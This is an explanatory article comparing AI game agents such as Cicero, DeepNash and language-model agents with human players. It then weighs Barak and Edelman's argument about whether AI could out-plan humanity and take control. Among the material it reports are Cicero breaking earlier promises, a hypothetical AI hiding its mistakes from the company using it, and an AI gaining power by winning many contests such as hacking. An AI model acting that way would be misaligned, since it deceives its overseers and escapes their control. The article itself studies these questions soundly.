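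Cicero's messages reflect its current plan, so they are mostly honest when it sends them. But Cicero makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so it can later break a promise that matched its earlier plan.

Messages also change Cicero's moves. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that England will withdraw. It then pulls back its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England refuses, Cicero attacks. If England accepts but asks Cicero to abandon two positions, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

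### How far ahead did it look?

Cicero simulates only the current turn's orders. A separate value network then estimates every player's final score from the resulting position. League games ended after eight in-game years, each with two movement turns, so at the start of a game this estimate had to cover up to 16 turns.

Any long-term judgement therefore comes from the value network, which Meta trained through self-play while keeping the moves close to those of human players. For example, Cicero can ally with Austria if the value network gives the resulting position a high score, but it doesn't work out in advance that it will conquer Turkey with its ally and then turn on Austria.

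However, Cicero's value network receives the board and recent orders but not the conversations. It therefore gives a position the same estimate whether a neighbour is loyal or furious about a broken promise, unless the neighbour's recent moves differ. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero didn't model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game. Even when Cicero discussed later turns, its planned orders for them came from a model that imitated people, because computing them properly took too long.

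### The 2022 league

Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022, against 82 different people. If a game ended with nobody controlling a majority of the 34 supply centres, each player's score was the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. For example, if the survivors held 12, 8, 6, 4 and 4 centres, the leader would get 144/276, or 52% of the score, with 35% of the centres.

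Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Meta described this as more than double the human average, but scores in each game add up to 100%, so every point Cicero gained also lowered the human average. An equal share would be 14.3%, and Cicero got 1.8 times that.

Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Of the 18 people who played at least five, only one had a higher average, 35% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

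Scores vary a lot from game to game. In Meta's tournament without messages, an average over 50 games had a standard error of about four percentage points. If scores in the league varied as much, the standard error was about 4.5 points for Cicero's average and about 8.5 points for the average of the person who beat it. Cicero was clearly better than a typical opponent, but we can't tell whether that person was really better than Cicero.

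The conditions also left out some of what makes Diplomacy hard. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and no game went past 1908 in the game's calendar. Players couldn't see one another's usernames and didn't know that one of them was an AI agent. As with AlphaStar on Battle.net, nobody could study Cicero in one game and use what they learned in the next.

### Did the five-minute clock help Cicero?

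Cicero could negotiate with all six other players at once, because Meta ran each conversation on a separate machine and used a seventh to update its orders. A person writing to one player has to keep the other five waiting. AlphaStar had a similar advantage when it played without having to move a camera.

Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to produce each message, so it didn't type at superhuman speed. It sent 5,277 messages in the league, or about 132 a game, which is roughly one every 36 seconds of negotiation if a game lasted all 16 turns. Its opponents together sent it about 160 a game, so it didn't win by sending more messages than it received.

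Bakhtin and colleagues tested sending more messages only against other agents. They compared a quieter Cicero with one that used the league's settings and sent about four times as many messages. Against six agents that imitated people, the extra messages raised its average score from 32.0% to 50.4%. Against six copies of the quieter Cicero, the score rose only from 14.3% to 15.7%, which could easily be chance. The imitation agents had learned that someone who sends many friendly messages is usually a friend, so they were easy to exploit. Real players may be harder to win over.

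The short time limit also hurt Cicero by leaving it less time to plan, but it probably hid some of Cicero's mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that people missed its occasional contradictions partly because they were in a hurry, and expected longer negotiations to be a harder test.

Wongkamjan and colleagues gave human players ten minutes a turn, and Cicero still outperformed the humans. The researchers suggested trying 15 minutes, because inexperienced players might still have struggled with the number of messages in the early turns. No one has varied the time limit while keeping everything else the same. The limit probably helped Cicero, but it can't easily explain the whole result, because a similar agent did just as well in games without any conversations to keep up with.

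### What happened when researchers measured persuasion

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The people knew they were playing against a computer. Before each negotiation, they entered the orders they planned to give, and they marked each message they sent or received as truthful or a lie.

A program extracted the proposed moves from the messages. It counted persuasion as successful if the recipient's final orders included a suggested move that hadn't been in their original plan. It counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move and then didn't make it.

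| Sender and recipient | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People persuaded one another about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. They also seemed to break their word more often than Cicero did, but the evidence for this is weaker. When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked a sample, only about half of the broken commitments that the detection program had found were real, compared with 81% of the cases of persuasion.

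People may have distrusted Cicero for being a machine, so its lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that it argued badly. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people, although it seems to have broken fewer commitments than people did. They also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to other people. Cicero might have been more persuasive in the 2022 league, where nobody knew about it.

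Cicero's method could also have lowered its measured success at persuasion, because Cicero suggests moves that the recipient is already fairly likely to make. If the recipient had planned the move anyway, making it didn't count as persuasion.

The study reports that people could reliably identify Cicero by the end of a game. Their average F-score, which combines the share of Cicero's copies they found with the share of their accusations that were right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81. But about two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero, so if the score measures success at finding those copies, a player who accused everybody would get about 0.8.

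Meta's own data from the league also suggests that people cooperated better than Cicero, and distrust of a machine can't explain the difference there. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player then made that move. Cicero took part in 2.6 of these coordinated supports per game, compared with 3.5 for people. It would have taken part in 2.1 if it had kept the orders it planned before anyone spoke. Talking therefore helped Cicero coordinate, but it still coordinated less well than its opponents.

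### How much did the moves matter?

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games in the 2024 study, but it held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, Cicero would have been expected to win about 14 games, with about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. Wongkamjan and colleagues took the result as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. It is good evidence that Cicero was stronger than these players, but much weaker evidence than 20 wins from a single seat per game would be.

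A comparison by country avoids this problem. Cicero finished with more supply centres than people did for each of the seven countries. The difference was largest for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and Turkey (6.9 against 1.1), and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9). Having several copies of Cicero in each game may have helped, since they were probably better at predicting one another than at predicting people.

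Wongkamjan and colleagues also played 180 games with a copy of Cicero in every seat. Three of the seven copies could send messages. These were Cicero's normal messages, only its messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Players with the best kind of communication gained about 0.2 more supply centres than those with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. They concluded that Cicero's results depended mainly on its moves.

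The experiment can't show that talking to people is worthless, because Cicero is hard to persuade. Suggestions from other copies changed its plans only 7% of the time. Communication still had some value among copies of Cicero. In Meta's simulations, a version that neither sent nor used messages averaged 10.5% against six normal copies, well below an equal share of 14.3%.

### Diplodocus and the game without messages

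Moves are easier to assess in the version of Diplomacy without messages. Players can cooperate only through their orders, such as by supporting a neighbour's attack or leaving a border undefended. Meta built an agent called Diplodocus for this version. Its planning method was very similar to Cicero's, and it also looked one turn ahead.

Meta tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. In each game, one agent played six people, with five minutes a turn. The other two agents differed from Diplodocus mainly in what they had learned about people. DORA learned entirely through self-play, while BRBot learned to play well against a model that imitated people. Diplodocus trained against a mixture of habitual human play and stronger play.

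| Player | Games | Average score | Elo rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-rated person | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranking covers everyone who played at least five games, and the margins are standard errors. In the Diplodocus paper, Bakhtin and colleagues caution that, with margins this large, the results don't show that their agent is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot.

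Diplodocus scored twice as high as DORA because DORA had never learned what human players expect from an ally. Faster calculation and deeper search don't explain the gap, since both agents used the same kind of network and looked one turn ahead. Much of the skill in these games therefore seems to lie in judging how people will respond to a move.

Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Evidently, an agent's orders alone can make it an attractive ally.

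Diplodocus scored about as much without messages as Cicero did with them, which fits the view that Cicero's success came mostly from its moves. But the two agents faced different people, and removing messages also stops opponents from persuading one another. If people negotiate better than Cicero, an agent should do better in a game without messages. The similar scores therefore don't show how much Cicero's conversations helped or hurt it.

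### Is choosing good moves tactics or strategy?

Wongkamjan and colleagues write that Cicero "relies on strategy" and also that its performance comes from tactics. Its play does look tactical in that it starts afresh every turn and never commits to a plan. But a single turn in Diplomacy can include several choices that affect much of the game. A player who sends most of their armies east in the second year has in effect chosen an enemy, and may need years of game time to bring the armies back.

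One of Meta's simulations comes close to isolating this kind of judgement. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced Cicero's value network with one trained only on human games, and left the search and messages unchanged. The average score fell from 32.0% to 25.8% against six imitation agents, and from 14.3% to 8.2% against six normal copies of Cicero. Both versions could act equally fast, so the difference must come from how well they judged positions.

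That is good evidence of strategic skill, because the value network estimates the result of the whole game. It isn't conclusive, since some of the improvement may come from predicting more accurately which supply centres are about to fall. Meta didn't measure how many turns ahead the improvement extended.

Cicero was much less skilled at managing relationships. A strong human player might help a neighbour for several turns while preparing to betray them, or accept a small loss now to earn trust for later. Cicero could do something similar only if each step happened to look best at the time, and its value network could account for the other player's trust only through recent moves. Its record shows that an agent can beat most people at Diplomacy without this skill, at least in short, anonymous games.

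### Stratego

Stratego is another slow game in which players lack important information. Two players secretly arrange their pieces, then take turns moving them, each trying to capture the other's flag. They have to remember what they have seen, use it to work out the other's arrangement, and bluff. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of 10⁵³⁵ possible game states.

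*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, an agent that learned the game through self-play. DeepNash doesn't search through possible moves, because there are too many arrangements of hidden pieces to consider. Its network produces the opening arrangement, then chooses a piece and a destination each turn. Self-play suits Stratego better than Diplomacy because neither player needs an ally.

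DeepNash ranked third on Gravon, an online platform where expert players compete, and won nearly every match against earlier Stratego programs. It used neither dexterity nor deep calculation during the game, so they can't explain these results. This makes DeepNash stronger evidence than Cicero that a network can learn good long-term play without planning ahead, though a ranking doesn't show how it would do against a champion who had time to study it. Its memory may also have helped, because a program can keep an exact record of every piece it has seen, while people sometimes forget.

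More recently, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) reported in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that their agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Generals.io has hidden information, but this result is less useful here because the game runs in real time, so the scores could reflect speed as well as strategy.

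## How do language-model agents, which think slowly, play these games?

Meta built Cicero for one game, but general-purpose language models such as GPT-6 and Claude can play many, and their training text includes a lot about how people win them. Unlike the early StarCraft bots, they can explain strategy, such as why a player should expand early, but they act slowly, taking from a second or two to half a minute to choose a move. In studies from 2025 and 2026, language models often beat StarCraft II's built-in opponents when ordinary game code controlled the units. None of these studies shows a model matching strong human players. Slow thinking is part of the reason, but the models also make poor long-term decisions in games without time pressure.

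### What happens when the game doesn't wait?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so the time they take is roughly the total number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. As *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out, models usually train in environments that stand still while they reason. That suits programming, but not a game in which the enemy keeps moving.

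In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how thinking too long hurts performance in three simple games: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. The game advanced one step every 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, whether or not the agent had finished thinking. If it hadn't, the game used a default action, such as continuing in the same direction.

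One agent used DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to plan several moves at a time. It scored 0.92 out of 1 on average with 32,000 tokens per step, but only 0.05 with 4,000. In one Snake game, it worked out a route from a position the snake had already left, then followed the route into a wall.

Another agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning and so kept up at every speed. However, its score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones, because it went for the nearest food even when that would trap it. When R1 was forced to stop early, it scored only 0.01, against 0.39 for V3, because it was usually cut off before it had chosen a move.

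The best agent ran both models at once. R1 kept planning, and V3 read R1's unfinished reasoning just before each move. This agent still scored 0.58 at the fastest setting and 0.50 in the hardest games.

These games were slow by the standards of StarCraft or Dota. At 100 tokens a second, generating even 4,000 tokens would take 40 seconds. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary speeds in six types of arcade game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. They ran the same tasks both with the game paused during each reply and with it running.

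OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to reply, while TypeSafe AI's Jev took half a second. Jev is a decision model, which picks from a list of options instead of writing out its reasoning. GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six games when the games paused for replies. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points and Jev averaged 13.51, on a scale where 100 means reaching a target set for each game.

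Even a reply that takes less than a second can come too late. In one Snake game, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, and an agent took 824 milliseconds to choose a left turn. The turn was safe when the agent looked at the board, but the snake had moved down by the time the turn took effect, so it hit an obstacle and died. At the snake's speed, a 19-second reply would come about 28 moves late.

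| Model | Average reply time | Score with the game running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 19.0 s | 1.51 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.7 s | 2.44 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.6 s | 5.95 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 s | 16.62 |
| Jev | 0.52 s | 13.51 |
| Open-Jev-2B | 0.41 s | 1.65 |

Open-Jev-2B replied faster than Jev but scored about as badly as GPT-6.1-sol, so speed isn't enough. StartLux 27B scored highest of the 13 models tested but was still far from the targets.

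A slow model can help more by thinking between games. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures, try out alternatives in paused games and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's score rose from 13.51 to 24.19 without help from GPT-6.1-sol during play. The same instructions raised the score of another fast model, StartLux 4B, from 12.22 to 25.05, though about four-fifths of that gain came from one game. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also did their slow work during training.

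### StarCraft II with a program at the controls

Most language-model agents for StarCraft II read a text summary of the game and choose commands such as "build a Stalker" or "attack". A program then executes each command by giving orders to particular units. This lets the model decide strategy, such as what to build and when to fight, without controlling units directly.

The program can contain tactics of its own, so the separation is imperfect. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) adapted the interface of TextStarCraft II, the first environment of this kind, and removed overly specific routines from its attack and defend commands. Some of the skill in earlier results may therefore have come from the interface.

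The usual opponent is the game's built-in AI, which has ten levels. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists level 7, "Elite", as the highest that doesn't cheat. The levels above it get extra vision or resources.

*Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) reports that with expert prompts, GPT-3.5, an old model, won 75% of its games at level 6 and a few at level 7. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that chose lower-level actions, which left less to the program. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with extra training on the game. In *JEV-Star* (2026), Ma, Zhao and colleagues combined Jev with OpenAI's much slower GPT-6 Astra.

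| Agent | Model | Built-in AI level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TextStarCraft II agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | Won 12 of 20 |
| Expert-prompt agent | GPT-3.5 | 6 | Won 75% |
| StarEvolve | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 6 | Won 71% |
| StarEvolve | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 7 | Won 73% |
| JEV-Star | GPT-6 Astra and Jev | 5 to 7 | Won 4 of 4 |
| JEV-Star | GPT-6 Astra and Jev | 8 | Lost 1 of 1 |

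*Orak* (2025), a benchmark covering many video games, pauses StarCraft II while the model thinks, which removes the time pressure. All but one of the commercial models it tested won more than half their games against a built-in bot.

JEV-Star's games didn't pause. GPT-6 Astra wrote plans that specified the number of bases and workers, the spending priorities, and whether the army should attack. A typical plan took 28 seconds to write, and a new one arrived about every 51 seconds. Jev chose a command roughly once a second, and game code placed the buildings and moved the units.

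About two-thirds of Jev's choices were to wait, so it acted only about 17 times a minute. The slowest version of AlphaStar in DeepMind's experiment could take 26 actions a minute, although one of Jev's commands could send a whole army into battle.

Jev did much worse without the plans. In a 20-minute game at level 2, it trained 68 workers but never built a second base. A base costs 400 minerals, and Jev never had more than 335 because it kept spending on whatever it could already afford. The program listed only affordable options, so a new base never appeared among Jev's choices. Jev also called off five attacks within two seconds of ordering them. It was replying in about 0.4 seconds, so these failures came from poor strategy rather than slow replies.

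With GPT-6 Astra's plans, the program set minerals aside, and Jev ordered the second base within three minutes in all four wins. But Ma and colleagues caution that they had also improved other parts of the system by then, so they can't say how much the planning contributed. They also used only one map and one pairing of races, and four wins are too few to estimate a win rate.

The same pair of models did badly at controlling units. Ma and colleagues tested them in three battles on each of 35 small maps, with no economy to run. GPT-6 Astra wrote a plan for each map, and Jev followed it when choosing an action for every unit. The pair won only seven of the 105 battles.

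The game waited for every decision and then advanced by about a third of a second, so slow replies can't explain these losses. Jev usually chose to attack when a unit was ready to fire and had an enemy in range, but it rarely used kiting, which means backing away while a weapon reloads. In 930 cases where a unit was reloading with a melee enemy nearby and had room to retreat, Jev told it to keep attacking 794 times and to move away only 63 times. It could beat level 7 in full games without this skill because decent economic choices and simple attacks were enough.

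There is also evidence that language models play better when they can look ahead. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) gave two Qwen3 models a network that predicts what will happen after a proposed action, so they could revise the action before taking it. The smaller model's production stalled 53% less often for lack of supply (the limit on how many units a player can support), and the larger model's stalled 15% less often. The ratio of enemy losses to their own improved by about 21% for both. Looking ahead takes extra computation, so the improvement presumably came from better decisions rather than quicker ones.

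### Civilization: time to think, but hundreds of turns to plan

In the Civilization games, players build empires over hundreds of turns, and the game waits for each player to move. *SAGA* (2026) explains that planning is still hard because research, buildings, expansion and armies all depend on the same city production, so investing in one leaves less for the others. The only objective measure of these choices is the final score.

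In *Vox Deorum*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) came close to testing strategy on its own. In their version of Civilization V, a language model chose which kind of victory to pursue, what to research, and how to balance the economy and the army, while a scripted AI moved the units and ran the cities. They compared this setup with the same scripted AI making its own strategic choices, so execution was the same in both cases.

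Over 2,327 complete games, the win rates of the two models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.6, were statistically tied with the scripted AI's. Their strategic choices therefore worked about as well as its hand-written rules, although they pursued different kinds of victory. Matching the scripted AI isn't a high standard, since Chen and colleagues note that computer opponents in such games often need large bonuses to compete with people. But the models had only a simple prompt and mostly had to choose from the scripted AI's own list of strategies, and these limits may have kept them from doing better.

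*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) gave language models control of everything in Civilization VI, from grand strategy to individual units. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5 played a total of 23 full games against the built-in AI and won three, all among the 19 games at the easiest setting. Each game had several computer rivals, so a player as good as the built-in AI would also have won fewer than half, but three wins is still a poor record.

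The agents often lost track of what their rivals were doing. Their instructions advised them to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In eight of their 20 defeats, they didn't check in the last 20 turns, although a check would have revealed the threat. A person sees some of this information on the screen, but the agents had to request it. Andrews and colleagues don't claim that checking more often would have prevented the defeats.

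The agents also failed to carry out many of their own plans. Andrews and colleagues took 142 specific intentions from the agents' diaries, such as founding a second city, and checked whether the agents carried them out over the next ten turns. The agents completed between 48% and 66% of them, depending on the model, with partly completed intentions counted as half. Some of the rest may have been sensible changes of plan, which this measure can't distinguish from forgetting.

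### Diplomacy without special training

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play full games of Diplomacy, including negotiation, from a text description of the board. The models had no special training and did not use Cicero's planning method. Each model they compared played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model.

Larger models generally did better on a score that combined survival, supply centres and how early they won. But the game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid, even though the prompt listed every legal move. Cicero didn't have this problem because it chose from valid orders.

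The smaller models were also far too passive. 59% of Mistral-Small's orders were for units to stay where they were, and more aggressive instructions cut this to 24%. With the same instructions and no extra time to think, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. However, its opponents were also language models, and human players could unite against such an aggressive player.

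### Are they held back by speed, perception or planning?

None of these agents faced strong human players, and beating the built-in AI is weak evidence of how they would do against them. For example, DeepMind's imitation-only agents usually beat the "elite" bot, but the one that played against the public was rated far below TLO.

Slow replies matter most when a game demands a new decision every second or so. GPT-6.1-sol scored lower in all six arcade games when they kept running while it thought. In StarCraft II, a plan that took 28 seconds to write was still useful, because the decision to build a second base doesn't go out of date that quickly. In Civilization, the agents failed mainly because they didn't check on rivals or follow through on plans. Slowness wasn't the cause, since they had hours to play each game.

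Trouble reading images can't explain most of these results either, because the agents in StarCraft II, Civilization, Diplomacy and Pan and colleagues' arcade games all read text. Agents that work from images may have further problems. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model in the GPT-6 family, on tasks in which the scene keeps changing. Even when the real-time tasks paused for it, the model solved only 29.8% of them. On tasks that required it to understand how a scene changes over time but not to act quickly, pausing raised its success rate from 20.4% to 31.4%. The model therefore seems to have trouble understanding changes as well as keeping up with them, though these figures don't show how often it misread an image.

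### The Grok 5 challenge

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk announced that he wanted Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, to play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. The game is similar to Dota 2, with two teams of five heroes, and the match would test speed, perception and planning together. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), Grok 5 would have to watch the game through a camera, seeing no better than a person with normal vision, and learn to play by reading and experimenting.

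Grok 5 would also have limits on its reaction time and click rate, but reports differ on how strict they would be. Sheep Esports says they would match average human levels, while International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* says that Grok 5 could not be faster than a professional. The way the limits work also matters, because AlphaStar's first caps, which DeepMind based on human statistics, still allowed bursts of actions that no professional could match in battle.

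These limits may be easy for a language model to obey. Jev typically took 0.42 seconds to choose a command in StarCraft II, longer than a typical human reaction time, and it read text instead of looking at a screen. Grok 5 might struggle to reach human speed unless xAI trained a faster system to handle moment-to-moment play.

T1, the South Korean team that had just won the 2025 world championship, accepted the challenge. Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, replied "Let's Discuss", according to a second report by Sheep Esports (2025). T1's star player, Lee Sang-hyeok (Faker), said at a December news conference that he believed his team could win.

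Faker later discussed the match on South Korean television with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. According to NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話：人類的直覺AI是無法完全趕上的*, Lee Sedol warned that the match would be extremely dangerous for Faker if Grok 5 had no speed limit. Faker said there would be a limit, because the match would be meaningless if the AI could dodge every attack instantly. He wanted judgement and positioning to decide the match.

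International Business Times Australia reported that nobody had confirmed a date for the match as of April 2026. There seem to be no confirmed reports since then that it has been played, postponed or cancelled.

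## Do these results show that AI's advantage lies at short time scales?

AlphaStar's clearest advantage over MaNa in December 2018 was in fights that lasted a few seconds. A later version lost to him after repeatedly responding to the same raid in the same way. Barak and Edelman (2022) expect a similar contrast outside games. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”*, they argue that AI will far surpass people at work whose results anyone can judge quickly, but that extra intelligence will help much less with planning over years. The games provide some evidence about this claim, but it is not very direct, because even the longest game ends within a day.

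### Why would intelligence matter less over long spans?

Choosing a good action depends on predicting its consequences, and predictions get less accurate the further ahead they are. A sophisticated forecaster does much better than a simple one over short spans, but far enough ahead, small unknown details decide what happens, and the best forecaster does no better than someone using a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman give the example of weather, where heavy computation improves forecasts of days to weeks, but complex models lose their advantage over simple ones at longer range.

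Suppose, for example, that any error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days. Measurements that are 1,000 times more accurate would then extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousandfold increase in error takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000). Gaining another 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement.

Barak and Edelman think companies and countries are unpredictable in much the same way, because both depend on many people who are hard to predict. They support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2, but earned only a third as much. If running a large company depended mainly on processing information quickly, we would expect chief executives to score in the top 0.1%.

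Their other main argument is that long tasks are harder to train on, because an agent that gets a reward only at the end of a task has to reach the end to learn much. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the agent will finish a task of 100 steps about 37% of the time, but a task of 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which isn't possible in the real world.

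They claim only that this is more likely to be true than false. They also expect AI to overtake people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking.

### Why it matters for the fear of losing control

Many people worry that an AI system with its own goals could out-plan humanity, much as a chess engine out-plans a beginner. Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that such a system might exist, but they point out that the people competing against it would by then have powerful AI tools too. Some of these tools would do excellent short-term work without having any long-term goals.

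One thought experiment compares two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI runs the other at every level. Both firms have equally good engineers, so the main difference is who sets long-term strategy. If extra intelligence helps least with that job, the AI-run firm has little advantage.

The AI chief executive would also have trouble getting people to follow its strategy. In chess, the only explanation for sacrificing a queen may be an enormous tree of possible replies. A board would have to accept a strategy like that on trust, possibly for years, before seeing any benefit, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree.

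If they are right, an AI system that wanted power would be dangerous, but people could still resist it. They recommend more work on preventing attacks, such as by making software more secure, which would also protect against malicious people. They also recommend building AI systems that are just as powerful but restricted to short-term tasks.

### What did critics reply?

Some critics say the argument from chaos doesn't prove enough, because some things remain predictable. Economic growth and technological progress have long followed trends, and a planner can work back from slow changes like these to what to do now. The essay's defenders reply that simple rules are already enough to predict most of what is predictable over long spans, so a cleverer planner wouldn't gain much.

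Another objection is that a small lead in foresight can be decisive, even though the calculation above shows that foresight is hard to gain. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy can choose a better time to attack, and an investor whose forecasts are slightly more accurate than others' can bet heavily on them.

Critics were especially doubtful about the evidence from Swedish chief executives' test scores. Companies look for charisma, experience and other qualities as well as intelligence, and very few people are exceptional in all of them. The average executive would therefore have only a fairly high score even if greater intelligence always made executives better at the job. The scores also cover only the range of human ability, so they don't show how a far more capable system would do. These are good objections, and the Swedish data therefore deserve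 little weight.

One critic questioned whether the human chief executive would remain in charge. A person can read perhaps a thousand pages of reports a day, while an AI system could read far more of the data that a company such as Amazon keeps on its customers. If AI advisers do all the analysis, the executive can either decide from a summary, losing whatever the details would have added, or simply approve what the advisers recommend, in which case the advisers together have become a long-term planner.

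People might also be unable to trust their AI tools. Suppose a company discovers that a system hid its mistakes months earlier, and trains it not to. The system may learn to be honest or to hide its mistakes for longer. In the second case, the company has accidentally given it a long-term goal.

Another reply is that people are bad at long-term planning too. AI systems may do worse on longer tasks, but their advantage over people shrinks only if their performance drops faster than ours. Barak and Edelman's arguments about noise and training mostly concern how hard long-term planning is for AI, so they don't settle whether its advantage shrinks.

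### How well do the games fit the claim?

Barak and Edelman count winning a chess game, designing a bridge and picking stocks for the coming week as short-term goals. Their long-term goals include increasing a country's GDP over a generation. By that standard, every contest discussed here is short-term, from a five-second fight to a six-hour game of Diplomacy, so an agent with superhuman judgement about when to expand in StarCraft wouldn't prove them wrong. The games can only test whether AI's advantage shrinks as the time to a result grows from seconds to hours.

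AlphaStar's games against MaNa best fit the pattern of an advantage at short time scales. It fought faster than professionals do in all five of its wins, but the later version kept falling for the same raids. Korzekwa notes that professionals don't win tournament matches by getting an opponent to repeat an obvious mistake. In OpenAI Five's loss to paiN Gaming, the agents similarly led in kills but used the map's resources poorly.

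Cicero persuaded people about half as often as they persuaded one another, but each attempt succeeded or failed within a single turn, so the result is little evidence about whether AI gets worse as time spans grow. It fits better with Barak and Edelman's separate doubt about how much intelligence helps in manipulating people. They compare manipulation to trying to talk a child out of a toy. Cicero also dates from 2022, so later language models may not share its weakness.

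Other results are evidence against the claim that AI's advantage lies at short time scales. Halving AlphaStar's action cap barely lowered its rating, at least against other AI agents. OpenAI Five went from losing to professionals to beating the world champions without reacting any faster.

AlphaStar's training also moved towards plans with slower benefits. According to DeepMind, agents early in the first training run favoured risky rushes that could end a game quickly. Later agents dropped these in favour of plans such as building extra workers to strengthen their economy. This shows that training could find such plans, but not that the agents looked ahead, since rushes stop working once opponents learn to defend against them.

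The most lopsided results in a slow game come from chess. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford gives 2882 as the highest Elo rating any person has reached and says the best programs are now above 3600. By the usual Elo formula, a program rated 3600 would score about 98% against a person rated 2882, counting a draw as half a win. This estimate is rough because chess programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

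Teams of a person and a program could once beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since DeepMind's AlphaZero, presumably because the human would now add nothing. This precedent raises doubts about the firm they describe, which has a human chief executive and AI advisers.

Chess is a poor test of an argument about unpredictability because both players see the whole board and no move has a random result. A program can calculate exactly where a sequence of moves leads, so calculating further keeps improving its play. Diplomacy and Stratego are better tests because they have hidden information. Cicero did very well at Diplomacy and DeepNash at Stratego, but neither was clearly better than the best human players.

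AI's lead over the best people is therefore largest where the future is easiest to calculate, as Barak and Edelman's argument implies. But chess programs have had decades of development, while Cicero and DeepNash were each among the first strong agents for their games, so the difference could shrink as agents for those games improve. Nobody has yet measured an agent's advantage over people at several time spans within the same game.

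### Can short-run skill win in the long run?

Even if AI has no special talent for long-term planning, it may not need one. One critic argued that such a system would avoid elaborate plans and concentrate on short contests it was likely to win, such as breaking into computers. It could then achieve a large victory by winning many of these contests.

Suppose a player has a 52% chance of winning each contest, independently of the others, and whoever wins the majority of contests wins overall.

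| Number of contests | Chance of winning the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 11 | 55% |
| 101 | 66% |
| 1,001 | 90% |
| 10,001 | 99.997% |

For a small advantage ε (here 0.02) and a large number of contests n, the chance of winning overall is roughly

Φ(2ε√n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the MMR formula. The player's expected lead grows in proportion to n, but the effect of luck grows only in proportion to √n, so luck matters less and less. A player with half the advantage needs four times as many contests to have the same chance of winning.

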